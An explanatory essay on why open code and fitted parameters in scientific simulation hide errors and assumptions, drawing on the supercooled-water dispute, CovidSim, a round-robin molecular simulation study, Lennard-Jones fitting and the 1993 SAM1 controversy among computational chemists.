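In one well-documented dispute, access to code helped in the way supporters of openness hope it will. Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C, but at about −40 °C it freezes almost instantly, so theorists use simulations to study the liquid at lower temperatures. Around 2009, Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found that simulated water could take two liquid forms in this region, one denser than the other. In 2011, David Chandler of Berkeley and his student David Limmer reported finding only one. Both groups had used the same water model, ST2, so they should have gotten the same result. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes the dispute in detail.

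Each group had calculated the free energy of the water at different densities. A phase, such as a liquid or a solid, appears as a basin in a graph of free energy. Princeton found two liquid basins and Berkeley found one. The groups compared methods and swapped test configurations but couldn't find the cause of the disagreement, and they soon communicated only through journals.

The Berkeley researchers Chandler and Limmer, in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*, attributed some of the contrary results to simulations that were too short. They thought that what looked like a second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. The Princeton group hired Jeremy Palmer, who made its program three or four times faster, but longer runs still showed two liquids. Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) reported that six sampling techniques all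 gave this result. They also promised to publish their code with documentation, partly in the hope that the Berkeley group would do the same.

Palmer had suspected a bug in the Berkeley program since at least 2013, when the Princeton team first asked for the code. Nobody at Berkeley refused, but they didn't send it. Limmer later said that he had been willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable by outsiders. In 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that his group had used LAMMPS, a standard package, and that the scripts were available on request. The Princeton team requested them, appealed to the journal's editors, and eventually received a working version. Palmer found three or four suspicious places in about a week, and the team spent a few months testing them.

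The fault was in a trick that made the program faster. Berkeley had used a Monte Carlo method, which proposes random changes to the arrangement of the molecules and accepts or rejects each one. In the usual rule, a change that raises the total energy by ΔE has a probability of acceptance of

p = e^(−ΔE/kT),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Berkeley generated its proposals with short molecular dynamics runs. In the standard form of this method, each short run begins with new random velocities, drawn from the distribution that belongs to temperature T. The Berkeley program instead chose pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms. Palmer's team found that the molecules then behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than the temperature on record. At that temperature, the model has only one liquid. When the team put in a standard procedure, the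 disagreement disappeared.

Most of the Berkeley program had always been open, since anyone can read the LAMMPS code, but the mistake was in the small part that Berkeley had added. Chandler said that the codes were standard and documented. That was true of LAMMPS, but it did little to help a reader who wanted to know what Berkeley had done with it. According to Palmer, nobody could have reconstructed the algorithm from the published paper.

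But access alone did not expose the error. Limmer and Chandler had the code for years and saw nothing wrong with it. Palmer's team had a conflicting result that gave them a reason to look, enough experience to guess where the error was, and knowledge of what a correct program should produce. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), a conference abstract, describes the errors as easy to detect with three consistency checks based on statistical mechanics. These checks resemble the tests against exact theory that Frenkel recommends, and Limmer and Chandler could have run them in 2011.

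Limmer continued to defend the work after Chandler's death in 2017. He argued that an unconventional way of setting velocities need not be wrong in principle. That is fair, but it does not account for the wrong temperatures. His reply did not pass peer review, and other groups have since confirmed Princeton's calculations. However, the outcome concerns only the ST2 model. When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether the outcome had brought anyone closer to knowing if real water has two liquid phases, he said no. Later simulations at Princeton have strengthened the case for two phases, according to the American Physical Society, but the transition between them remains difficult to detect by experiment.

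### What people learned from the CovidSim code

CovidSim's code became public under much more pressure. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London used the model in March 2020 to advise the British government on the new coronavirus. Their report estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. Ferguson said that the program consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, which he had written more than thirteen years earlier to study influenza. Software engineers helped tidy it up, and the group released a version in late April.

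Programmers who read the code complained about its style and lack of tests. They also noticed that two runs with the same settings could give different numbers, and some concluded that the results were worthless. Some variation between identical runs is normal on a modern computer, though a few of the discrepancies did come from bugs. *Reproducibility and the Concept of Numerical Solution* (Lenhard and Küster 2019) describes customers of a supercomputing centre who regularly make the same complaint about differing results.

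The reason is that computers round off numbers, so the order of an addition can matter. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep far more digits, but they also do far more additions. A parallel computer divides the work among many processors, which do not always finish in the same order. Lenhard and Küster note that programmers can force a fixed order, but this makes the program slower. For a model that relies on chance, as CovidSim does, it usually makes more sense to compare averages over many runs.

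Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the program in the spring of 2020 to see whether he could reproduce the results in the March report. Most of his numbers were within 5 per cent of the published ones, which was good evidence that Ferguson's group had honestly reported what their program produced. The rerun did not test whether the program's assumptions were sound, because it used the same assumptions.

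A separate team, Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021), investigated the assumptions in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They varied the model's parameters within plausible ranges and measured how much each contributed to the spread of the results. If Y is an output, such as the number of deaths, and Xᵢ is one of the parameters, a standard measure of its influence is

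Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The denominator is the total variance of the output. To get the numerator, one fixes Xᵢ, averages the output over all the other parameters, and calculates the variance of that average across the values of Xᵢ. A ratio of 0.3 means that Xᵢ by itself accounts for 30 per cent of the output's variance.

Of the 940 parameters, 19 had most of the influence. Three of them accounted for up to two-thirds of the variation: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the effect of social distancing. The model magnified uncertainty in the inputs by up to 300 per cent. Its predictions also fitted the observed deaths poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the parameters could not be the whole problem, and that the model's structure and the scenarios it assumed also needed examination.

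A person could read every line of CovidSim without discovering any of this. The code names the parameters but doesn't show that a handful of them matter far more than the rest. In Beisbart's terms, the study improved people's understanding of why the outcomes arise, because it showed how those outcomes would change under different assumptions. Publishing the code made this work much easier for outsiders, but somebody still had to think of it, find the computing time and run the model many times.

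### The same model in eight programs

Small groups wrote CovidSim and Berkeley's addition to LAMMPS largely for their own use. Well-established packages might produce fewer surprises when people use them without modification. *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017) tested this for molecular simulation. Five German research groups used eight programs, all with public source code, to calculate the same properties of the same models. Hasse and Lenhard, who wrote the account of the argon model, were among the organisers.

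The groups simulated four simple liquids (ethane, propane, n-butane and isobutane) using three force fields. They calculated density and potential energy for each combination, which made 24 tasks, and each task covered twelve combinations of temperature and pressure. All the groups simulated 512 molecules, and nearly all the programs used the same cut-off of 14 ångströms. The study tested whether people could agree on what a given model implied, so nobody compared the results with the real liquids, and the force fields didn't need to be accurate.

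The groups worked separately and sent their results to a coordinator in Kaiserslautern. The first results differed enormously, mostly because of mistakes in the input or misunderstandings. The coordinator told each group only which of its results were far from those of the others, and the groups kept checking their settings and trying again for about six months. Schappals and colleagues believe that some of the errors would have remained hidden if each group had worked alone.

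One difficulty was that the programs describe the inside of a molecule in different ways. Butane is a chain of four carbon atoms that can twist about its middle bond, and the energy depends on the angle of the twist. Some programs use the formula

U = c₀ + c₁ cos ψ + c₂ cos² ψ + c₃ cos³ ψ,

where ψ is 0° when the chain is stretched out. Others use a different formula and an angle φ that is 180° in the same position. For one of the force fields, the four coefficients are about 1,010, 2,019, 136 and −3,165, in units of kelvin. At ψ = 0° they add up to zero, so the stretched chain has the lowest energy, as it should. But if someone put φ into this formula by mistake, the stretched chain would have an energy of

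1,010 − 2,019 + 136 + 3,165 ≈ 2,292 kelvin,

and the chain would prefer to fold back on itself. The person would have copied every coefficient correctly from the published source.

By the final round, the groups had removed most of the gross errors. The table shows the remaining spread around the average at one of the three pressures, for a force field with fixed-length bonds (OPLS) and for a version of it with stretchable bonds.

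| Liquid | Density, fixed bonds | Density, stretching bonds | Energy, fixed bonds | Energy, stretching bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethane | ±0.2% | ±4.9% | ±0.2% | ±1.4% |
| Propane | ±0.2% | ±3.6% | ±0.2% | ±1.1% |
| n-Butane | ±0.4% | ±2.2% | ±1.6% | ±9.7% |
| Isobutane | ±0.6% | ±1.0% | ±1.0% | ±4.4% |

With fixed bonds, all the densities agreed to within 1 per cent, which is good enough for many purposes. But the differences were often larger than the statistical errors the programs reported. A simulation samples a limited number of configurations, so its average is always a little uncertain, and a program can estimate this uncertainty from the scatter in its output. If sampling had been the only source of error, the results should have agreed within these margins. Even two groups using the same program sometimes got results that differed by more than this.

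When bonds could stretch, the densities differed by up to about 50 kilograms per cubic metre, which Schappals and colleagues consider unacceptable for many applications. The largest disagreement was over ethane, even though it is the simplest of the four molecules. The team suspected the treatment of the stretching but did not find the exact cause. The time step did not seem to be responsible, since two sets of LAMMPS results agreed even though one used steps ten times as long as the other.

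The feedback may have made the groups' final results agree more closely than they would in ordinary research. Only groups told that their results were unusual had a reason to look for mistakes, so a mistaken but typical result could go unnoticed. Schappals and colleagues remark that it is fairly easy to adjust the settings to get a desired value. They stopped when time ran out and expected that further rounds would have changed the numbers again.

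All eight programs were open, so the study cannot show how much openness helped. It also began with two commercial programs whose source code was secret. Their first results were very poor, and after unsuccessful discussions with the suppliers, the organisers dropped them without publishing their names. They took this as a sign that the reliability of software is closely related to whether scientists can inspect it. Two unnamed programs are weak evidence for that, especially as the open programs also began with very large errors. A more modest conclusion is that users of a closed program depend on its supplier to find out why it gives a strange answer.

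Open source code did not guarantee that errors would be explained either. Tinker, one of the eight programs, gave wrong energies throughout, and nobody had found the reason when the study ended. A typical program of this kind has about 100,000 lines of code. Schappals and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 70 errors per thousand lines, so they expect several hundred to several thousand errors per program. Most will not affect a given result, but users cannot easily tell which ones do.

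### Agreement through a common set-up

Schappals and colleagues concluded that nobody can entirely avoid such systematic errors once a simulation becomes complex enough. Craven, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Reproducibility and Replicability of Molecular Dynamics and Monte Carlo Simulations*, are more hopeful. They summarise the 2017 densities as mostly within 1 per cent, which understates the disagreement in the results for stretching bonds. They suspect that much of the disagreement arose before the programs started to run.

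They used the Molecular Simulation Design Framework, or MoSDeF, a set of tools that takes one description of a model and prepares the input for several programs, so the user no longer has to translate each formula and angle by hand. With this common set-up, the programs gave consistent densities, even for more complex models. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was avoidable, and that the written description of a force field left users too much to interpret.

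Consistency of this kind can hide errors, however. The groups in 2017 prepared their inputs independently, so when they agreed, they were unlikely to have all made the same mistake. If a shared tool contains an error, it can pass that error on to every program, and the results will still agree. The tool therefore needs especially careful testing, though this is easier to organise than testing every user's private scripts.

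### What else reproduction requires

A result is computationally reproducible if others can obtain it again from the same code and data. Many reformers treat open code as the main requirement. Hocquet and Wieber favour open code but think it naive to expect so much from it. They argue that reproduction also depends on consistency, sustainability and inclusivity. Consistency means that people can be sure which version of the software they are using and on what kind of system. Sustainability means that the software keeps working as computers change. Inclusivity means that people outside the original group can use, test and develop it.

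All of these caused trouble in the cases above. The CovidSim code the public could download was a tidied version of the program behind the March report, so a critic and a defender might be discussing slightly different programs. Limmer's scripts presumably worked well enough for him, but he lacked the help to make them usable by others. And permission to run CovidSim is of limited use to someone without the computing time for a proper sensitivity study.

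Open source code gives users more freedom to examine and improve a program, but it can also make it harder to know which version produced a published result. Gaussian's owners restrict the use of its code because they fear that modified versions will spread and cause this problem. That may not be the company's only motive, but the problem is real. A scientist can reduce it by publishing the exact version, the input files and the settings along with the result.

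Someone also has to pay for developing and maintaining the code. Chemists were already arguing about disclosure in 1993, and they argued again in 2015, when one of them called for open source to become standard practice. Ten developers of commercial packages replied that quantum-chemistry programs are too complicated to maintain without paid professionals. Hocquet and Wieber, who analyse this exchange, observe that universities give researchers little credit for writing software and even less for maintaining it. Much of the work falls to students and junior researchers, who may damage their careers by doing it. Critics of commercial software reply that scientists need to work on the code themselves to understand how it is intertwined with the model.

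Suppose a group publishes a well-documented program with its input files, and everyone who runs it gets the same density for liquid argon. A reader can find the line that sets ε to 120 kelvin, change the value and see how this affects the result, but the line does not show how somebody arrived at 120.

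## Why do fitted parameters hide assumptions?

The line of code that sets ε to 120 kelvin makes sense only together with a formula. For two argon atoms at a distance r, the Lennard-Jones potential gives the energy

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶].

The twelfth-power term represents repulsion and the sixth-power term attraction. When r equals σ, the two terms cancel and the energy is zero. The energy is lowest, at −ε, when r is about 1.12σ, which is about 3.8 ångströms with Rahman's values. So ε is the energy it takes to pull the two atoms apart from that distance.

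The formula also contains the numbers 12 and 6, which few users think of as parameters. The 6 has a basis in physics. In 1930 Fritz London found an approximate solution to the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, in which the attraction depends on the inverse sixth power of the distance. *On the history of key empirical intermolecular potentials* treats this as a major advance. The 12 was chosen for convenience. John Lennard-Jones, who proposed these exponents in 1931, worked with tables of logarithms, and a twelfth power is the square of a sixth power. According to Hasse and Lenhard, quantum chemists know that 12 describes the repulsion poorly, but it is still the usual choice even though no one needs the tables anymore.

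### How ε and σ make up for the 12

A model with a poor exponent can still work well because modellers fit ε and σ afterwards. In *Boon and Bane*, Hasse and Lenhard describe the cycle of guessing, simulating and comparing as a feedback loop. When the output disagrees with the measurement, the modeller can change either the equations or the parameters. Changing a parameter is usually easier, and optimisation software can do it automatically.

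This comparison involves only the final result. Suppose the exponent makes the repulsion too strong, so that the simulated liquid is not dense enough. The modeller sees only the low density, and can correct it by reducing σ a little so that the atoms sit closer together. The density is now right, but σ combines the diameter of an atom with a correction for the exponent. ε and σ also make up for the forces that three atoms exert jointly, which the model ignores, and for whatever the cut-off leaves out. These are compensating errors, because the values describe an atom wrongly but improve the fit by cancelling mistakes elsewhere. Hasse and Lenhard say that adjustment "disguises" a model's flaws rather than removing them.

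Hasse and Lenhard distinguish two types of parameter in the argon model. Modellers set type 1 parameters, such as the exponents, before the loop begins, and adjust type 2 parameters, such as ε and σ, inside it. The division isn't sharp, since modellers sometimes fix a parameter after a few trials, but it helps to explain why the assumptions are hard to see. A reader who looks up ε and σ finds two plausible physical quantities, with no sign of how much their values depend on the earlier choice of exponents.

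Kulakova, Arampatzis and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental data over quantum mechanics simulations for inferring the repulsive exponent*, tested that decision by fitting the exponent of the repulsion along with ε and σ. The best exponent was about 6.5 when they used measurements of how the atoms in argon are arranged, and 12.7 when they used quantum calculations for an isolated pair of atoms. An earlier team had fitted viscosities and pressures and settled on 12, though it had not tried anything below 10. The best exponent therefore depends on the data, and it affects the best ε. In Kulakova and colleagues' formula, the lowest energy is −ε if the exponent is 12 but only about −0.12ε if it is 6.5, so ε would have to be more than eight times as large to describe an equally strong bond.

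Published values also differ when the exponents stay at 12 and 6. Sallermann, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *ChemFit*, fitted the model to 139 measured densities of liquid argon and got an ε of 118.7 kelvin and a σ of 3.396 ångströms, close to Rahman's values. They also list a 1999 fit with 125.7 kelvin and 3.345 ångströms, and an ε of 142.95 kelvin from a 1971 paper by Barker. Barker's value probably belongs to a more elaborate formula that puts the forces among three atoms in a separate term. If so, some of the difference between 143 and 119 comes from what the simpler formula leaves out, though in a table the two numbers look like rival measurements of the same thing.

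Fitted parameters also depend on one another, even when they belong to separate terms in the formula. The Stockmayer potential extends the Lennard-Jones formula to molecules with a positive and a negative end. It adds a third parameter, the dipole moment, which chemists can also measure in the laboratory. But if a modeller fits all three parameters at once, the dipole moment takes whatever value works best with the fitted ε and σ, which may differ from the measured value. Hasse and Lenhard quote the chemists Phillip Bowen and Norman Allinger, who made the general point in 1991 that if a modeller makes an error or an arbitrary decision about one parameter, the others shift to reduce its effect.

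Hasse and Lenhard conclude that the fitted values depend on each other, on the data and on the fitting procedure, so none of them means much alone. They compare such a model to the Tardis, the time machine in *Doctor Who* that is bigger on the inside than it looks from the outside. They prefer "Tardis" to "opacity" because modellers handle the parameters openly. That seems right for the people who do the fitting, but not for someone who receives only the number 120. Hasse and Lenhard themselves say that researchers who take over such a model usually "buy a pig in a poke", meaning that they accept it without inspecting it.

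### A wrong model that fits

In a real simulation, nobody can say exactly how much of each mistake has gone into ε. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, therefore use an example that is simple enough to check by hand. A person puts an amount of effort x into a machine and gets an amount of work y out of it. Without friction, y would equal θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the machine actually follows

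y = 0.65x / (1 + x/20).

Suppose a modeller who doesn't know about the friction fits y = θx to four perfect measurements, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The usual method, least squares, picks the θ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this model, that is

θ = Σxy / Σx² = 16.74 / 30 ≈ 0.558.

The table compares the fitted model with the real machine, and with the same model if somebody put in the true efficiency.

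| Effort x | Actual work | Model with θ = 0.558 | Model with θ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.58 | 6.50 |

Over the range of the measurements, the fitted model is wrong by 10 per cent at most, and by only 1 per cent at x = 3. Real measurements contain noise, so a modeller might well accept these errors. But at x = 10, the model predicts 5.58, while the true value is 4.33, so the prediction is 29 per cent too high.

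The number 0.558 is an average of the ratio y/x at the four points, weighted towards larger values of x, with more than half the weight on x = 4. It therefore depends on the machine's efficiency, the friction between x = 1 and x = 4, the choice of those four points, and the decision to minimise squared errors. If the modeller had minimised squared percentage errors instead, θ would have been 0.576. Someone who read only "efficiency: 0.558" in a handbook could not know what else the value depends on.

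More data would not help. O'Hagan's slides on the same machine, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), show that with unlimited measurements, the fitted value is 0.605 if they lie between x = 0.1 and 2, but 0.529 if they lie between 2 and 6. With 91 noisy measurements between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.528, with a stated uncertainty of 0.007, but it differs from the true value by about 17 times that uncertainty. With only 11 measurements, the stated uncertainty is 0.023, so the extra data make the modeller more confident of a wrong answer. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) calls such estimates "pseudo-true" values. Their uncertainty describes how well the modeller knows the best value for the wrong model, not how far that value is from the real quantity.

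A compensating error can also make an improvement look like a mistake. Suppose a second modeller discovers the friction and adds the correct term for it, but keeps the published value of θ, 0.558. The new model is 14 per cent too low everywhere, even at x = 3, where the old one was almost perfect. Someone who judged the two models by their output would probably throw out the correct term. The second modeller has to fit θ again to see any benefit, which is easy with one parameter but takes a lot of work in a climate model with many tuned parts.

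### When many values fit equally well

The machine data at least single out one value of θ. Often the data cannot do even that. In the model

y = abx,

measurements of x and y can determine only the product ab. If it is 6, then a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, or 0.1 and 60, and no further measurements of x and y would settle the matter. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. A modeller can still publish a = 2 and b = 3, perhaps because the search happened to start nearby, and a reader might take both numbers for findings.

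*A Child of Prediction* recounts how Lennard-Jones met this problem in 1924. An earlier form of his formula had four adjustable numbers, two exponents and two factors. Measurements on argon gas could not determine all four, so he guessed the exponents, 13 and 4, and fitted only the factors. The result did not match the measurements well, but the practice of choosing the exponents first survived.

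Hydrologists speak of equifinality when many combinations of parameter values match the observations about equally well. *When to Make Mountains out of Molehills* uses the term and reports tests of a four-parameter river model on 303 British catchments, using 500,000 combinations of values and six measures of error. The fitted values depend on which measure is used. Someone who studies droughts, for example, may prefer a measure that gives more weight to low flows, and will get different parameter values for the same river.

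Data can pin down a parameter tightly even when its value is wrong, as with θ in the machine example. Jehn, Chamorro and colleagues (2019) warn in *Trade-offs between parameter constraints and model realism* that tight parameters lend credibility to models that are too simple. They built five models of the upper Fulda, a river in Germany, and all five could reproduce the daily flow well. Fitting narrowed the range of a typical parameter by 95 per cent in the simplest model, which had seven parameters, but by less than half in the most complex ones. However, the simplest model completely failed to predict how long periods of low flow last, and the complex models did better on most such tests.

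Many models lie between these extremes. The data determine some combinations of their parameters precisely and others hardly at all, and researchers call such models sloppy. Suppose a model has two outputs, a + b and (a − b)/1000, each measured to within 0.01. These measurements fix the sum of a and b to within 0.01, but their difference only to within 10. If the measured outputs are 20 and 0, a and b could both be 10, or they could be 14 and 6.

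Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, looked for this pattern in 17 published models of processes such as cell division and the daily rhythms of plants and flies. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when its parameters changed. This gave a set of numbers for each model, called eigenvalues, which measure its sensitivity to different combinations of parameter changes. In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The distance one can move the parameters before the behaviour changes noticeably is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue. In those models, one could therefore move the parameters over a thousand times further in the loosest direction than in the tightest, roughly as in the example with a and b.

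All 17 models were sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that, in most cases, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 per cent even if the model were exactly right and modellers had 100 times as many data points as parameters.

### Why fit at all?

The same research also provides one of the best arguments for fitting. An earlier model of how rat cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters, which its builders fitted to 68 data points. After fitting, every parameter could still plausibly vary by more than a factor of 50. But the model made fairly precise predictions about the effects of intervening in the cells, and experiments confirmed some of them. This was possible because the data had fixed the combinations of parameters that mattered for the predictions. Measuring the parameters one by one would have been less efficient, since a single poorly known value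 could have spoiled the predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues advise modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameters.

The machine example partly supports them. If someone has to use the frictionless model, the fitted value of 0.558, though wrong, predicts better than the true value of 0.65 at every effort in the table except x = 1. Even at x = 10, the error is 29 per cent with the fitted value and 50 per cent with the true one.

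In much of science, modellers also have no alternative to fitting. With few exceptions, nobody can yet calculate the properties of real fluids from basic physical laws, as Hasse and Lenhard point out. They discuss the van der Waals equation of 1873, which relates the pressure p of a fluid to its temperature T and its volume per mole v:

p = RT/(v − b) − a/v².

R is a universal constant, a stands for the attraction between molecules, and b for their repulsion. The form of the equation comes from theory, and it explains why a substance can exist as liquid and vapour at the same time. But the theory simplifies so much that nobody can work out b for a given fluid from quantum chemistry. Fitting a and b to measurements makes the equation useful to engineers. It has also led to more than 400 variants of the equation, many of them used only by the group that proposed them. Hasse and Lenhard suggest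 that a physical model should not need more adjustable parameters than a purely statistical curve that describes the data equally well, because if it does, the physics is presumably contributing nothing.

The defence is strongest when a fitted model is used only for prediction, under conditions like those of the fit. It is weaker when people treat a parameter as a fact about nature or apply it to another problem. Kulakova and colleagues found that, with the usual exponent of 12, argon vapour and liquid argon required quite different values of ε. A chemist may also want to predict a property that played no part in the fitting, or to use the values for a different molecule. Hasse and Lenhard regard success in such cases as the real test of whether a model has captured any physics. Even for the same substance, a value may fail in another force field, because it compensated for errors that the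 new force field does not share.

### What a term for the model's error can repair

Statisticians can make some of the hidden error explicit. Instead of assuming that the machine follows y = θx apart from noise, they write

y = θx + δ(x) + noise,

where δ(x) is the amount by which the model is wrong at x. In 2001, O'Hagan and a colleague, Kennedy, proposed treating δ as an unknown curve and estimating it from the data along with θ. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends such a term if the errors that remain after fitting follow a smooth pattern. In the machine example, the remaining errors are 0.06, 0.07, 0.02 and −0.06, which are small but not random. *The parameters uncertainty inflation fallacy* (2016) gives a case with the Lennard-Jones potential. The fitted ε and σ reproduced measured viscosities only roughly, and the errors rose and fell with temperature. A standard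 measure of misfit, which should be about 1 for a sound model, was 6.6.

The extra term works well for predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan reports good predictions for the machine at x = 1.5, which improve with more measurements. But we cannot use the term to find the true efficiency, because θ and δ are themselves non-identifiable. The model matches all four measurements exactly if θ is 0.558 with the errors just listed, but also if θ is 0.65 with errors of −0.03, −0.12, −0.25 and −0.43. The term also helps little at x = 10, where no measurement shows how large the error is.

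A modeller who knows a little physics can rule out the first set of errors. Friction cannot make a machine do more work than it would without friction, so δ should never be positive, and it should vanish when the effort is close to zero. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) shows how such knowledge can help. An ordinary fit to the machine gave 0.566, and adding one rough constraint on the error raised this to 0.628. Another setting gave exactly the true value, 0.65, but a modeller could only have picked that setting by already knowing the answer.

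*Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified model of blood flow to data from a more complete one. The more the simplified model left out, the further the estimated resistance of the blood vessels was from the true value. Adding an error term and some prior physical knowledge made the stated uncertainty a reasonable guide to the true value. Still, *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) offers the rule of thumb that an error term can correct a model's predictions, but that correcting conclusions about its parameters is much harder.

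A correction added to a model's predictions also applies only to the property that the modeller fitted, as Pernot and Cailliez (2016) point out in *A critical review of statistical calibration/prediction models handling data inconsistency*. A correction for an argon model's viscosity errors, for example, cannot be added to its density predictions. Modellers can instead widen the stated uncertainty of ε and σ until it covers the model's errors, and use those wider ranges when they predict other properties. But the resulting margins may be too wide under some conditions and too narrow under others.

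### What a reader needs to know about a fitted value

A missing explanation is easier to prevent than to reconstruct. For readers to understand what an ε of 120 kelvin contains, the people who fitted it would have to publish:

- the exact formula and units, with the reasons for any numbers they set beforehand, such as the exponents;
- the measurements they used, including the temperatures, pressures and uncertainties, and any measurements they left out;
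- how they measured the error and how much weight each measurement had;
- the starting values, the search method, the order in which they adjusted the parameters, and their reason for stopping;
- the program and its version, and settings such as the cut-off and the time step;
- the error that remained at each point, and how a change in one parameter affects the best values of the others;
- tests on data they had not used for fitting, and the conditions under which they think the values are safe to use.

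Sallermann and colleagues report much of this information for argon. They name the source of their 139 densities, which cover temperatures from 100.9 to 143.1 kelvin, and give the formula for the error. They also say they deliberately started from absurd values, an ε of 503 kelvin and a σ of 1.5 ångströms, so their result did not depend on a good first guess.

Hasse and Lenhard say that modellers should choose program settings, such as the time step, so that they affect the results as little as possible, and should never adjust them to improve the fit. Otherwise, the model may agree with experiment in one program but not in another. But they do not think a paper can record every detail, down to the compiler version. They also note that many authors leave out the fitting details because writing them up is tedious. Chemists have quarrelled over cases in which developers did not disclose the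 parameters at all.

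## How did hidden parameters become a dispute among chemists?

One such dispute began in June 1993 on the Computational Chemistry List, an email list chemists had started two years earlier. A chemist announced results from a new method, SAM1, before publishing a full account of how it worked. Over the next ten days, eighteen subscribers wrote twenty-nine posts. In *Models, parameterization, and software*, Wieber and Hocquet (2020) reconstruct the argument from the list's archive and conclude that fitted parameters make chemists' methods and software opaque together. In an earlier draft, *Computational Chemistry as "Voodoo Quantum Mechanics"*, they call the dispute the list's first flame war, or angry public exchange.

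The chemists were angry partly because they depended on so many parameters. A model of argon needs two, but a force field for drugs or proteins may need thousands.

### Two ways to calculate a molecule

Since the late 1920s, quantum chemists have tried to calculate the properties of molecules from the Schrödinger equation. They called their strictest methods *ab initio*, Latin for "from the beginning", because the results were supposed to follow from universal theory without any tinkering. These methods took so much work that chemists with desk calculators, and later with spare time on the first supercomputers, could handle only small molecules. If a calculation describes the electrons with M mathematical functions, the repulsion between electrons alone requires about M⁴/8 separate quantities. With 100 functions, that is 12.5 million, and a molecule twice the size needs sixteen times as many.

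In the 1950s and 1960s, organic chemists and biophysicists developed a much cheaper approach called molecular mechanics. It treats a molecule like a classroom ball-and-stick model in which the sticks are springs. If a bond has length l, its energy is

E = ½k(l − l₀)²,

where l₀ is the bond's natural length and k is its stiffness. Similar formulas cover the bending of angles and the twisting of chains, and atoms that are not bonded attract and repel each other much as argon atoms do. A computer can work through these formulas quickly even for a large molecule. But the theory does not supply k or l₀, so chemists had to fit them, and values that worked for sugars might fail for peptides. Each group fitted its own force field to its own choice of measurements. According to Wieber and Hocquet, this was the longest and hardest part of the work.

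Semiempirical methods, which emerged in the 1960s, keep the equations of quantum mechanics but leave out many of the repulsion terms and replace others with fitted parameters. Here too, rival groups produced different sets of values. Software packages later combined both kinds of method. Chemists arguing on the list in 1993 switched between discussing the two because they had the same complaints about both.

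### One new atom, thousands of possible values

A force field cannot use the same values for every carbon atom. Two carbons joined by a single bond are about 1.54 ångströms apart, but a double bond brings them to about 1.34. Modellers therefore sort atoms by element and surroundings into categories called atom types. A carbon with four neighbours has a different type from a carbon with three. Many modellers also distinguish a carbon double-bonded to oxygen, as in a ketone, from one double-bonded to another carbon, as in an alkene. The program uses the types of the two atoms in a bond to look up its k and l₀.

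A force field with too few atom types gives poor results, but one with too many has more parameters than anyone can fit. If there are n atom types and every combination needs its own parameters, there are n(n + 1)/2 kinds of bond, n²(n + 1)/2 kinds of angle between three atoms, and n²(n² + 1)/2 kinds of twist in a chain of four atoms.

| Atom types | Kinds of bond | Kinds of angle | Kinds of twist |
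|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 550 | 5,050 |
| 11 | 66 | 726 | 7,381 |
| 30 | 465 | 13,950 | 405,450 |

The eleventh atom type adds 2,518 combinations, and most need at least two numbers. Real tables are far shorter, because many combinations never occur and modellers often let a twist depend only on its two middle atoms. Still, Wieber and Hocquet write that a single unfamiliar atom could set off an "avalanche" of new parameters.

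If a value was missing, the program stopped. Chemists guessed the missing values, often by using the value for a similar atom, and programmers wrote routines that filled them in automatically. The run then finished, but the user might not be able to tell the fitted values from the filled-in ones. Two packages could also offer the same force field but fill in its missing values differently.

Semiempirical methods also had missing parameters, sometimes for whole elements. Their developers usually began with carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, so a chemist who wanted to study a compound of sulphur or boron might find no values for that element.

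### The announcement of SAM1

On 23 June 1993, Andy Holder, a chemist at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, told the list that SAM1 now had an "official reference". SAM1 was the newest semiempirical method from Michael Dewar's group, after MNDO and AM1. The paper mainly listed results for many molecules, and Holder promised a fuller description within a year. He was also president of Semichem, which sold AMPAC, the only program that could run SAM1.

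Graham Hurst of Hypercube, another software company, replied the next day in *SAM1 reference* (1993) that the post disturbed him. He argued that if Holder had not published the method, nobody could verify the results, and the journal should not have accepted them. Mark Thompson, who developed a free modelling program called Argus at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, agreed. He had not yet seen the SAM1 paper, but said he would never recommend publishing results from a method that its developers had not described well enough to reproduce.

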